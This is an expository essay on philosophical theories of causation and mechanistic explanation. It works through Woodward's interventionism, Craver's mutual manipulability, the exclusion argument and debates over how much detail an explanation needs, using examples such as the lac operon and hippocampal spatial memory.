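Woodward replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the intervention need not be physically possible. We only need a well-supported theory from which we can work out what would happen if the moon alone moved. In Newtonian physics, the tidal effect falls with the cube of the distance, so a moon twice as far away would have about one-eighth of the effect. This seems a reasonable answer, but it brings laws back into the account, since without Newton's we could not tell what would happen.

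The claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black is harder to rescue, because we have no clear idea of what it would be for this very raven to become a kitten. Pearl's method lets us set any variable to any value, so we could still write a model in which the claim is true. A supporter of Woodward's stricter view would replace it with a claim about the genes and chemical reactions that produce the pigment, since somebody could change those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the line between impossible and incoherent changes is not very sharp. Coarse variables raise a separate difficulty, because nobody can change one without also changing the finer variables on which it supervenes.

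Nancy Cartwright objected that the interventionist account ties causation to one test and overlooks the others. Interventionists reply that researchers can confirm a causal claim in many ways, including by observation alone, but that the claim is always about what would happen under an intervention.

### Dependence and production

In 2004, Ned Hall distinguished two concepts of causation. An effect depends on a cause if it would have been different had the cause been different. A cause produces an effect if it brings the effect about through a connecting process, as when one billiard ball pushes another. Woodward's definition is about dependence, while Salmon's processes and Machamer and colleagues' activities are about production.

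One event can depend on another without a physical process connecting them, and a physical process can connect them without dependence. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, its death depends on the failure, but no physical process runs from the gardener to the plant. When a chalked cue strikes a billiard ball, the ball carries away some of the chalk but would have moved in the same way without it.

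Backup systems are a harder case for dependence. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group would take over if the first failed. Switching off the first group makes no difference to the trait, although that group actually produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a geneticist can combine two interventions, keeping the second group inactive and then switching off the first. The trait now disappears, so it does depend on the first group once we hold the backup fixed.

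There is some evidence that people use both concepts. In 1992, the psychologists Schlottmann and Shanks showed people moving objects that appeared to collide. They varied the delay before the second object moved and, separately, whether a collision made it more likely to move. When they asked whether the first object looked as if it had made the second one move, longer delays lowered the ratings, but the likelihood had no effect. When they asked how necessary the collision was, the likelihood mattered much more than the delay. Woodward links the first judgment to production and the second to dependence, although he notes that this interpretation is his own.

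### The lac operon

*E. coli*, a gut bacterium, makes the enzymes that digest lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out why. The bacterium has three genes for these enzymes next to a stretch of DNA called the operator, in a cluster known as the lac operon. The operator controls whether RNA polymerase, which copies genes into RNA, can reach the genes. Another gene makes a protein called the repressor.

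1. When there is no lactose, the repressor binds to the operator and keeps the polymerase away from the enzyme genes.
2. When lactose arrives, the cell turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
3. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which can then no longer block the operator.
4. The polymerase transcribes the genes, and the cell makes the enzymes.

Allolactose stops the repressor from blocking transcription and does not act on the genes or the polymerase. Philosophers call this double prevention. On Woodward's account, allolactose is clearly a cause, because an intervention that adds or removes it changes whether the cell makes the enzymes. It is much less clear that allolactose produces the enzymes, since no energy passes from it to them.

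Machamer and colleagues list four kinds of basic activity in molecular biology: geometrical-mechanical, electro-chemical, energetic and electro-magnetic. Binding fits into this list, but Woodward points out that the overall relation between allolactose and the enzymes does not. We also can't call the overall relation productive just because each step is, since the first event in a chain of causes does not always cause the last. In Michael McDermott's example, a dog bites off a man's right forefinger, so he uses his left to press a button that sets off a bomb. The bite causes him to press the button with his left hand, and that press causes the explosion, but the bite does not cause the explosion, since he would have set off the bomb anyway.

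Woodward proposes that a model of a mechanism must describe organized parts, each behaving according to a generalization that is invariant under some interventions. The parts must also be modular, meaning that we can in principle change how one behaves without changing the others. We can then work out what the whole would do if any part were different. For example, biologists can replace the repressor gene with a mutant form that makes no repressor. The enzyme genes still work, and the cell makes full amounts of the enzymes with or without lactose. If lactose switched the genes on directly, these cells would still need it to make the enzymes.

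A second experiment uses bacteria with defective copies of both the repressor gene and the gene for one of the enzymes, so the bacteria make none of that enzyme. When they receive working copies of both genes, they make the enzyme for a while and then stop, presumably because enough repressor has built up to block the operator.

Machamer and colleagues could reply that every stage involves an activity, since allolactose binds to the repressor, the repressor releases the DNA and the polymerase transcribes the genes. But the released repressor does not act on the polymerase, so no activity connects the last two stages, which is a problem for a definition that requires each stage to produce the next. They could treat the repressor as outside interference rather than part of the mechanism, but that would leave out what determines whether the cell makes the enzymes. In their own example, the voltage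 gate of the sodium channel similarly removes a barrier but does not push sodium through.

Woodward's account also faces a problem because its modularity requirement is hard to meet. Woodward notes that psychologists often draw mechanisms as boxes joined by arrows, with little evidence that one box could change while the others stayed the same. He takes this as a reason to doubt the diagrams, but someone more confident in them might doubt the requirement instead.

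### Do activities make the counterfactuals true?

A defender of activities can accept Woodward's claim about the operon, that the cell would stop making the enzymes if we removed the lactose, and ask why it is true. The defender answers that the repressor would bind to the operator, and binding is an activity. On this view, changing under intervention is a reliable sign of causation, but causation itself is the activity. Jonathan Waskan defended a similar position, on which a causal claim asserts that some actual mechanism connects the cause to the effect.

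Woodward replies that the existence of some mechanism is not enough, as the chalk on the billiard cue shows. To identify the right kind of connection, we have to ask what makes a difference. Similarly, tracing the connections between two brain areas does not show what either contributes to movement. Neuroscientists find that out by, for example, damaging an area or recording its activity during different tasks.

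Another, more general worry is that a counterfactual can be true only if something actual makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that if patients would recover on a drug, biochemists can probably explain why. But it does not follow that they could describe the biochemistry without further counterfactuals. The same seems to hold for activities. If binding is the exercise of a causal power, as Piccinini holds, it may well make the claim about the enzymes true. But we can only describe a power by what it would do in various circumstances, so we still need counterfactuals to describe activities.

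The two accounts compete as definitions of causation. A strict production theory implies that the gardener did not cause the plant's death, Woodward's definition implies that he did, and further facts about the plant will not settle which is right. But as accounts of explanation, they mostly answer different questions. People knew for many years that taking aspirin made a difference to headaches without knowing how. Biochemists later found that it blocks tunnels in two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, which stops them from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and swelling. COX-1 also makes a prostaglandin that protects the stomach, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 might relieve pain without upsetting the stomach.

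The mechanism explains how aspirin works and lets us answer a new what-if question. But many things happen in the body after someone takes aspirin, and to tell which of them belong to the mechanism, we need to know what pain relief depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Glennan and Craver, both leading mechanists, have drawn on Woodward's account of causation.

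## Intervening on wholes and on their parts

While a rat finds its way through a maze, its hippocampus is active, its heart beats faster and its whiskers move, but not all of this belongs to the mechanism of spatial memory. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver adapted Woodward's account of causation to work out which parts belong to a mechanism. He used the term "constitutive relevance" for the relation between a mechanism as a whole and the parts whose activities make it work.

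### Levels within one mechanism

Craver also uses this relation to define levels. One thing is at a lower level than another if its activity is a working part of what the other does. The hippocampus is therefore one level below the rat that remembers the maze, and the strengthening of connections between hippocampal cells is one level below that. The rat's liver is also part of the rat, but it isn't at a lower level in this mechanism unless it contributes to remembering.

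Such levels are local because every mechanism is a mechanism for doing something. Craver, Glennan and Povich point out in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there are mechanisms only of particular things that a worm or its nervous system does, not of the worm or the nervous system itself. A heart cell therefore has a level in the mechanism that circulates the blood, but it has no level relative to a receptor in the hippocampus.

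Craver and colleagues hold that a whole and its working parts cannot cause each other, because a cause and its effect must be separate events. For example, a nerve impulse includes a rise in voltage, so the impulse does not cause the rise. The rise causes the later fall in voltage but not the whole impulse, since it would then have to cause itself. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, suggest that a lower-level event can influence a higher-level one, as when the decay of an atom causes a nuclear chain reaction. On Craver and colleagues' view, if the decay is the first step of the chain reaction, it causes the later steps but not the reaction as a whole.

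### Mutual manipulability

According to Craver, three findings are enough to show that a part's activity belongs to a mechanism:

- The part is a part of the whole.
- Some intervention on the part's activity changes what the whole does.
- Some intervention on what the whole does changes the part's activity.

This is the mutual manipulability criterion. Both interventions have to work in the conditions that the request for an explanation is about.

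Neuroscientists have tested the role of the hippocampus in spatial memory both by damaging it and by stimulating it. In 1982, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water. Rats with a damaged hippocampus were much worse at finding it. They could still swim to a platform that they could see, so they had not lost their sight, their ability to swim or their wish to get out. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus in mice doing a spatial memory task in a virtual environment. They used light to activate a few cells that normally fire at places that mattered for the task, and this changed how the mice behaved.

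An experimenter can test the other direction by engaging the whole, letting an animal find its way around, and recording what the part does. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of rats as they moved about. They found that some cells, now called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one place. Together, these experiments seem to show that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism of spatial memory.

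The rat's heart is a harder case because it seems to meet all three conditions. It is a part of the rat, stopping it would end the search for the platform, and swimming makes it beat faster. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025) mention in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver treats a beating heart as a background condition for mental tasks, not as a component. We could exclude the heart because stopping it disrupts everything the rat does, whereas damage to the hippocampus leaves the rat able to swim to a visible platform. That seems a sensible reason, but it requires the effect to be specific, which the three conditions do not.

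Craver also says that a part is irrelevant if changing it does not change the whole's behavior and changing the whole's behavior does not change the part. If only one of these conditions holds, the criterion does not settle whether the part is relevant. Yet Craver sometimes excludes a part in such cases. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when someone performs a mental task, but preventing the increase does not prevent the person from performing it. Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini infer that he must be treating manipulability in both directions as necessary for relevance. Craver and colleagues insist that he only ever called it sufficient.

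### Why no intervention on the whole is clean

Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that the intervention on the whole is impossible. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The touch makes certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The movement supervenes on these events, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes.

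Suppose we touch the plant to intervene on its movement and see whether the release of ions changes. An intervention on the movement with respect to the ions must affect them only through the movement. But the release of ions is part of the movement, so if wholes do not cause their parts, the touch affects the ions by some other route and is not such an intervention. The same is true of anything else that makes the leaves move and changes the ions. Philosophers call a manipulation "fat-handed" when it affects the outcome by more than one route.

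The same problem arises when an experimenter puts a trained rat in the pool. This starts the rat's search and makes its place cells fire, but the firing is part of the search, not an effect of it. Interventions on parts don't have this problem, because a part can change while the behaviour of the whole stays the same.

The argument implies that no experiment ever meets Craver's criterion. If meeting it is necessary for a part to be relevant to a mechanism, then no part is relevant to any mechanism. The result is less absurd if meeting it is only sufficient. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel describes the underlying charge as inconsistency, since Craver used a theory of causation to spell out a relation that he says is not causal.

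Bert Leuridan suggested in 2012 that constitutive relevance is a kind of causation after all, running in both directions. The touch could then affect the ions through the movement. But the movement and the release of ions would cause each other while both were happening, and an event could cause one of its own parts. Most mechanists reject the proposal because of these consequences.

### Parts between an input and an output

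Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but they deny that experimenters do this. They describe what the whole does as a process from an input to an output. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. The tap is the input, the backward movement is the output, and a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML fires in between. An experimenter who taps the worm and records from ALML intervenes on the input, which is a separate event from the firing of the neuron. In the water maze, the input is putting the trained rat in the pool, and the output is its arrival at the platform.

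They replace the original criterion with four conditions, which together are enough to show that a part is relevant:

- Preventing the part's activity while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part's activity produces the output.
- When the input produces the output, the part is active.
- The activity in the experiments on the part is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity that occurs when the experimenter provides the input.

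The last condition rules out some misleading combinations of results. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire extremely fast can kill it. But brushing the worm does not kill ALML, because the firing rates it produces do not overlap with the rates that kill the neuron.

Craver and colleagues conclude that a part is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output, but they do not claim that every such part will meet the four conditions. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one may have no detectable effect, although both are normally part of the mechanism. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the pedal cranks. Without the bracket, pedalling would not move the bicycle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket.

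Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket is not causally between anything, because pedalling has no effect on it. It is a standing condition, like the oxygen that lets a match start a fire. If all standing conditions count as components, gravity is a component of cycling. We could exclude gravity because it is not a part of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement that a component be part of a larger thing. They dropped it because some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, do not belong to any definite object. Baumgartner and Casini's objection seems right, and Craver and colleagues would probably have to restore the requirement, at least for standing conditions.

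Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part meets all four conditions but never carries any influence from the input to the output. The input can affect the output through another component, and the background conditions determine what the part responds to and what it affects.

| Background | Does the input affect the part? | Can the part affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
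|---|---|---|---|
| A | No, it is active anyway | Yes | Preventing the part's activity |
| B | No | Yes | Stimulating the part |
| C | Yes | No | Providing the input and recording from the part |

If experimenters run each experiment in the background where it succeeds, they will wrongly conclude that the part is relevant. Using the same background throughout would prevent this mistake, since at least one experiment fails in each of A, B and C. Craver's original criterion came close to requiring this when it mentioned the conditions relevant to the explanation. But the requirement is hard to meet in practice. The experiments on spatial memory used rats in a pool and mice in a virtual environment, so to combine their results we have to assume that the hippocampus works in much the same way in both.

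A more general complaint is that the new account turns constitutive relevance into ordinary causation. Tapping the worm changes the input but not the phenomenon, which is that taps lead to backward movement. Changing the phenomenon would take something like rewiring the worm's nervous system. Craver and colleagues can answer that the firing of ALML is still part of the whole process, even though we use causal tests to find it. This preserves the relation of part to whole, but constitutive relevance is then no longer a separate kind of dependence that experiments detect.

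The bigger problem for neuroscientists is probably that the four conditions cannot rule anything out as irrelevant. The changes in blood flow fail the condition about preventing the part's activity, but so does one of a pair of kidneys, which is a relevant part. Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones, so he needed a way to show that an explanation includes something irrelevant.

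Baumgartner and Casini prefer to make the lack of a clean intervention part of the definition of constitution. On their view, a set of parts constitutes what a whole does if everything that causes the whole's behaviour also changes at least one of the parts. No part in the set may be superfluous for this purpose, and the connection must hold however many further causes researchers consider. A barometer reading and a storm fail this test, because somebody can move the needle without affecting the weather. Nobody has found a way to make a mimosa's leaves move without changing something in its cells, and the best explanation is that the changes in the cells make up the movement.

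This theory includes both kidneys, though not necessarily in the same set, and excludes the bicycle's bracket. It can also exclude changes in blood flow if no suitable set contains them. But researchers can never examine every possible cause, so their conclusion remains open to revision. They also need to know in advance which things are parts of which.

### The exclusion argument

Coarse and fine descriptions of the same thing raise a similar problem. Suppose a rat turns left because it remembers that the platform is on the left. Its memory supervenes on the state of its brain, so an experimenter cannot change the memory without changing the brain. From the 1980s onwards, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this relation to argue that the memory seems to have no effect of its own. His exclusion argument has three main premises:

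1. The memory supervenes on a brain state but is not identical to it.
2. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. If a property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect.

The rat's turn is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause. If that cause is the brain state on which the memory supervenes, premise 3 implies that the memory does not cause the turn. Kim excluded a second cause because an action would otherwise resemble a death in which two assassins fire fatal shots at once. Two sufficient causes can coincide, but it would be strange if they did so every time anyone acted on a memory. A critic can reply that the comparison is misleading, because the assassins act independently, whereas the memory could not exist without some brain state that realizes it.

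Kim thought that if mental states are to have effects, we should identify them with physical states, which means giving up premise 1. This is difficult if the memory is multiply realizable, since one memory cannot be identical to each of several different brain states.

Interventionism seemed to offer another reply to exclusion arguments. Baumgartner notes that philosophers including Lawrence Shapiro, Elliott Sober and Peter Menzies claimed that it protects higher-level causes from these arguments. On this view, if changing what the rat remembers would change which way it turns, its memory is a cause of the turn, whether or not its brain state is also a sufficient cause.

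Baumgartner argued in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009) that Woodward's definition leads back to Kim's conclusion. To show that the memory causes the turn, we need an intervention that affects the turn only through the memory. But whatever changes the memory also changes the brain state, and the brain state affects the turn. If the memory and the brain state are distinct, the manipulation affects the turn by a route that bypasses the memory. No such intervention is therefore possible, and by Woodward's definition the memory causes nothing. Baumgartner claims that his argument needs weaker premises than the classical one, and it does not assume that a second cause is excluded.

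### Woodward's amended definition

Woodward (2011) replied in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed when testing for a cause. When we test whether barometer readings cause storms, we have to hold air pressure fixed, because the needle can move while the pressure stays the same. But a rat's memory cannot change while its brain stays exactly the same, so we cannot test the memory's effects by changing it while holding the brain fixed.

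According to Baumgartner and Gebharter, Woodward's amended definition allows an intervention on X to affect Y only through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience. It also does not require us to hold such variables fixed.

Suppose that brain states p₁ and p₂ both realize a rat's memory that the platform is on the left, and that p₃ and p₄ realize the memory that it is on the right. The original definition would require us to change the memory from left to right while the brain stayed in p₁, which is impossible. The amended definition lets us move the brain from p₁ to p₃ or p₄. If the rat then turns right in both cases, the change in its memory made a difference. Woodward confirms in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its realization at the same time.

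However, the experiment would give the same result if the brain states did all the causing. Woodward can reply that the memory and the brain state are not competing causes in the way that the barometer and the air pressure are. Baumgartner and Casini report that he refuses to call such a manipulation a common cause, because it must be possible to change the two effects of a common cause independently. They answer that if the memory and the brain state are distinct, there are still two routes, whatever the manipulation is called. Both sides can accept the same experimental results, so the dispute is about whether a route through a variable's own realization should count against it.

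Woodward's answer seems better suited to choosing a level of explanation, because Baumgartner's demand would disqualify every coarse variable that is distinct from its realizations. Under that demand, the pressure of a gas could not cause a piston to move. The demand could also rule out the brain state as a cause, if that state were described in terms of cells and supervened on a state of particles. Someone who keeps the original definition must either identify each higher-level cause with its realization or accept that only the most detailed variables have effects. On the second option, nothing would have effects if there were always a finer description.

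Woodward has to accept that his test cannot separate the contribution of a higher-level variable from that of its realization. We also need to know which variables supervene on which others before we can use the test. A researcher who wrongly assumed that a rat's fear supervenes on the level of one hormone might not control for the hormone, and so might credit fear with changes that the hormone caused directly.

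Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the amended definition is too broad when applied to parts and wholes, because it would make the mimosa's movement and the release of ions causes of each other. To prevent this, they add that some intervention must change the cause strictly before the effect changes. A memory can change before the rat turns, so it can still cause the turn. The mimosa's movement overlaps in time with the release of ions, so neither causes the other. Craver's criterion then no longer leads to a contradiction, but a manipulation of the mimosa's movement remains fat-handed. Its results could come from a shared cause alone, so Baumgartner and Gebharter also require that every intervention on the whole be fat-handed in this way.

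In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward (2020) defends downward causation, in which a higher-level variable affects a lower-level one. Craver and colleagues reject causation between mechanistic levels, but they disagree with Woodward less than it appears. They accept higher-level causes and reject only causation between a whole and its own working parts. Their view therefore allows a rat's memory to cause a later change in its leg muscles. An experimenter testing that claim will have to change the rat's brain along with its memory, as any neuroscientist would expect.

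## How much detail a mechanistic explanation needs

Experiments can show that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism of spatial memory without settling how much detail about the hippocampus an explanation should include. The hippocampus consists of cells, which contain receptors, which consist of atoms, and a description could stop at any of these levels.

Machamer and colleagues say that biologists' descriptions "bottom out", or stop, at components that a scientist, research group or field treats as fundamental or unproblematic. Neurobiologists who study how animals behave stop at a higher level than those who study the molecules in nerve cells. In molecular biology, descriptions usually stop at molecules and ions, and at activities such as bonding and diffusing. When Machamer and colleagues wrote, molecular biologists rarely used quantum mechanics to describe a chemical bond.

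### Schemata and sketches

Biologists also leave out detail above the level where they stop. A schema, as Machamer and colleagues use the term, is an abstract description of a type of mechanism, which biologists can fill in with known parts and activities. Their example is a diagram James Watson published in 1965, in which DNA gives rise to RNA and RNA to protein. By then, biologists knew a good deal about the steps each arrow represents. A sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody can yet fill.

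Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis was a sketch, because it had no step for ordering the amino acids. It also showed no RNA, although biochemists knew that the structures where proteins form contain it. Watson's 1954 diagram included an ordering step, in which amino acids fit into holes in RNA. The physicist George Gamow had first put the holes in DNA, and Watson moved them because biochemists had found that proteins do not form directly on DNA. Zamecnik's diagram needed an addition, whereas Watson's needed a different activity to replace the fitting into holes.

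A diagram is a sketch if biologists don't yet know the steps it leaves out and a schema if they do, so we can't tell which it is from how much detail it shows. An arrow from RNA to protein marked a gap in 1953 but abbreviated a known series of steps in 1965. Machamer and colleagues themselves use both words for Watson's 1954 diagram. The difference matters because biologists learn something new by filling a gap in a sketch, but not by writing out a schema in full.

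Leaving out detail also does not always make a description more general. Machamer and colleagues define abstraction by how little detail a description includes, and generality by how many cases it covers. Watson's 1965 schema covers most protein synthesis in most species. In some RNA viruses, however, the schema is

RNA → protein,

and in retroviruses it is

RNA → DNA → RNA → protein.

These are just as abstract as Watson's schema but cover far fewer cases. A detailed description can also be very general. The genetic code, which lists the amino acid for each group of three bases, is much more detailed than Watson's arrows and holds in almost all species. Removing detail does sometimes widen the scope. For example, "nucleic acid → protein" would cover all three schemata. But anyone who defends a coarse explanation because it is general has to show that it covers more cases, not just that it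 is short.

### Whether the stopping point is a standard

A biologist who ends an explanation at hydrogen bonds is following the custom of the field, but the custom might not be a good one. Machamer and colleagues mostly describe the custom rather than evaluate it. They think no logical argument explains why fields end their explanations with activities such as bonding, and that what scientists find intelligible varies with time and discipline. They suspect that what we find intelligible depends partly on our senses, because we see things collide and feel ourselves push and pull, then extend these ideas to molecules.

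They also hold that an incorrect explanation, such as Watson's holes, can make a phenomenon intelligible. The old idea that nerves vibrate internally likewise shows how nerves might carry signals. This seems right about understanding, and it helps explain why Watson's proposal was worth testing. But it also means intelligibility cannot be the standard for a good explanation. Requiring truth as well is not enough, because there are true descriptions at every level of detail.

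Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists need further constraints because an enormous range of models meets the conditions they agree on. A model of every atom in a neuron would meet those conditions, as would a model of the neuron's channels. If the habits of a field were the only further constraint, biologists could complete an explanation just by losing interest in the lower levels.

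Machamer and colleagues hint at a better reason for stopping when they say that anomalies rarely force biologists to look below the level of molecules, though some problem might. For example, some enzymes slow down much more than classical chemistry allows when chemists replace hydrogen with deuterium, its heavier form. Biochemists explain this by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through an energy barrier that it could not classically cross. If an explanation should stop only where more detail would not change the answer, stopping at molecules is a mistake for these enzymes, even if most biochemists do it. This standard depends on the phenomenon rather than the field, but a field's habits can be evidence that it is met, since researchers tend to look deeper when their explanations keep failing.

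### Whether more detail is always better

If explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, a fuller description would seem to explain it better. David Kaplan came close to accepting this in 2011, when he wrote that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Critics objected that the best explanation of why a neuron fires would then describe every atom in it, although neuroscientists deliberately leave out most of that detail.

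One reply is that neuroscientists leave out details for convenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he is committed to "more details the better", and points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. This reply justifies the omissions, but it suggests that the complete explanation would still be better for anyone who could handle it.

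In 2020, Craver and Kaplan gave a stronger reply. They argued that only relevant details add explanatory force, and that relevance depends on a contrast, a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The sodium channel shows how the contrast matters. Suppose we ask why the inside of a neuron became positive rather than staying negative. We need to know that the channels opened and that sodium was more concentrated outside. The exact ratio hardly matters, because even if sodium were only three times as concentrated outside, the Nernst equation would give an upper limit of

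25 × ln 3 ≈ +27 mV,

which is still positive. But if we ask why the voltage peaked near +50 mV rather than near +25 mV, the ratio becomes relevant, because a ratio of nine allows the higher peak and a ratio of three does not.

In his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, the philosopher Michael Strevens similarly notes that scientists usually want to explain approximate behaviour. If an ecologist's model predicts 300 rabbits next year, the ecologist normally means that there will very likely be about 300. A fox catching one rabbit may explain why there are 299 rather than 300, but it usually doesn't explain why there are about 300 rather than about 100.

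Scientists' interests still matter when an explanation is framed as a contrast. Someone could ask why every atom in a neuron followed exactly the path it did, and then every atom would be relevant. But Craver and Kaplan think interests determine only which question we ask, and facts about the neuron then determine which details are relevant to it. This is a better standard than stopping at whatever level of detail is customary in a field.

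Craver and Kaplan's reply works less well for the parts of parts. Replacing some of the amino acids in a channel's voltage gate can stop the channel from opening, so these amino acids are relevant to whether the neuron fires. The atoms in the amino acids are relevant for the same reason. If every relevant detail adds explanatory force, an explanation of the firing should improve each time we describe the neuron's parts more finely, which is much of what the critics complained about. Craver and Kaplan could answer that the amino acids make no further difference once we know that the channel has opened. That seems a good reason to leave them out, but it adds a rule to the test of making a difference, which the amino acids pass.

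### Patterns of organization

In 2013, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued that some mechanistic explanations succeed because they describe only how the parts are connected and leave out what the parts are like. Their example was network motifs, small patterns of connections that recur in cells. In one pattern, the coherent feedforward loop, a protein X switches on the gene for a protein Y, and another gene, Z, becomes active only when X is present and there is enough Y.

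When X appears, the amount of Y rises towards a maximum Yₘ:

Y(t) = Yₘ(1 − e^(−αt)),

where α is the rate at which the cell loses Y. If Z needs an amount K of Y, it becomes active after a delay of

T = (1/α) ln[1 / (1 − K/Yₘ)].

If the cell loses half of its Y every hour and Z needs Y to reach a quarter of its maximum level, Z switches on about 25 minutes after X appears. X therefore has no effect on Z if it is present for only ten minutes. When X disappears, however, Z switches off at once because it needs both X and Y.

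The pattern of connections explains why there is a delay at the start but not at the end, and any three genes connected in this way would behave similarly. It does not explain why the delay lasts 25 minutes rather than 50, because that depends on α and K, which in turn depend on the particular molecules. Craver and Kaplan can accept both points because the two questions involve different contrasts.

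Levy and Bechtel think that describing only the connections is part of what makes the explanation good, because it shows that the delay depends on organization. Craver and Kaplan disagree. They think that the advantages of abstract models, such as being easier to use, are not explanatory. Levy and Bechtel seem right about this example. A complete list of molecular details would allow us to calculate the delay, but it would not show that most of those details could have been different without removing the delay.

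### Strevens's procedure

In 2008, Strevens proposed a way to decide which details to leave out. He starts with a true description of an event's causes and the relevant laws, which together imply that the event occurs. The derivation has to trace the actual causal process, so the length of a shadow cannot explain the height of a flagpole. Strevens then removes one piece of the description at a time. If the event still follows from the rest, that piece made no difference to it. He also makes the remaining pieces less specific, as long as the event still follows.

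We can apply this to the ball that broke a window while a canary was singing. Suppose the ball was hard and red, had a mass of 0.5 kg and hit the pane at 10 m/s, so its kinetic energy was ½ × 0.5 × 10² = 25 joules. Suppose also that such a pane breaks whenever a hard ball hits it with at least 10 joules.

| Change to the description | Does it still follow that the window breaks? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
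| Remove the canary | Yes | Leave it out |
| Remove the ball's colour | Yes | Leave it out |
| Remove the ball's speed | No | Put it back |
| Replace the mass and speed with "at least 10 joules" | Yes | Keep the looser description |
| Replace "at least 10 joules" with "at least 5 joules" | No | Go back to 10 |

The remaining explanation is that a hard ball hit the pane with at least 10 joules, enough to break it. The same procedure removes the chalk on a billiard ball, a detail that caused trouble for Salmon. Strevens's view is stricter than Craver and Kaplan's because he does not treat leaving out irrelevant details as a mere convenience.

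The procedure handles backup causes well. Suppose a second ball was following the first and would have broken the window a moment later. As with the backup genes, the outcome would have been the same without the actual cause. But the second ball never hit the intact pane, so we cannot use it in a derivation that traces the actual process. If we remove the first ball from the description, we can no longer derive that the window breaks.

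However, we could loosen the description too far. Suppose we replace the description of the ball with "either a hard ball hit the pane with at least 10 joules, or a singer held a note loud enough to shatter it". Given the laws about glass and sound, it still follows that the window breaks. The new description is more abstract, but it seems a worse explanation because it leaves open which of two very different things happened.

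To prevent this, Strevens requires an explanation to be cohesive, which means roughly that the causal processes that fit it form a continuous range of similar processes. We can get from a light, fast ball to a heavy, slow one through small changes, each of which leaves the ball with enough energy to break the window. But "either a ball or a note" is not cohesive, because any series of small changes from a ball to a note passes through processes that fit neither half of the description. The procedure therefore has to stop before it reaches that description.

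Cohesion is harder to apply in biology. Strevens describes a simple model of natural selection in which the fitter of two variants comes to dominate a population. The model can apply both to moths that birds eat and to bacteria that an antibiotic kills, although these deaths have little in common physically. If cohesion requires physical similarity, "fitness" does not seem cohesive. Strevens can treat the word as a black box that stands in for the causes of death in a particular population, much as an arrow in a schema stands in for known steps. But the explanation would then be incomplete until somebody specified those causes.

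Many biologists would probably say that the difference between being eaten and being poisoned does not matter to why the fitter variant spreads. A defender of cohesion could agree and require similarity only in the respects that matter. But the procedure was supposed to identify those respects, so it cannot depend on our already knowing them.

### Minimal models

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens, like many mechanists, holds that every explanation of why or how something happens is causal, at least in an extended sense. Batterman and Rice (2014) disagree in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that some very simple models explain the behaviour of real systems, but not because they share features with those systems.

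One of their examples is a lattice gas, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles hop between the points of a grid, moving only in a few fixed directions, and collisions between them preserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Real molecules do not move like this. Yet if we average over many particles flowing through a channel, we get the same pattern as in a real fluid such as water. The flow is fastest in the middle and slows to zero at the walls, with a speed of

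v = vₘ(1 − d²/R²),

where vₘ is the speed in the middle, d the distance from the middle and R the distance from the middle to a wall. Halfway to the wall, both the model and the real fluid move at 75 per cent of their top speed.

Batterman and Rice think the model explains this pattern because we can show that the model belongs to a class of systems whose differences do not affect their large-scale behaviour. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defends the same approach and calls such a class a universality class. On this view, a scientist who leaves out the differences between molecules and hopping particles also has to show why they do not matter.

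Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, treats critical phenomena as the paradigm case. Every fluid has a critical temperature, Tc, at which its liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Just below Tc, the difference in their densities is proportional to (Tc − T)^β. The exponent β is about 0.33 for many chemically different fluids, so halving the distance from Tc leaves about 80 per cent of the difference in density. Some magnets have the same exponent, although their atoms behave quite differently from the molecules of a fluid.

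Physicists explain this with a method called the renormalization group. They replace each small block of molecules with one averaged unit, work out how these units affect one another, and then repeat with larger blocks. At each step, most differences between the fluids get smaller, until the same description fits all of them. This shows that the chemical differences do not affect the exponent. Removing details from a description of one fluid would not obviously show that, because it would not explain why other fluids behave the same way.

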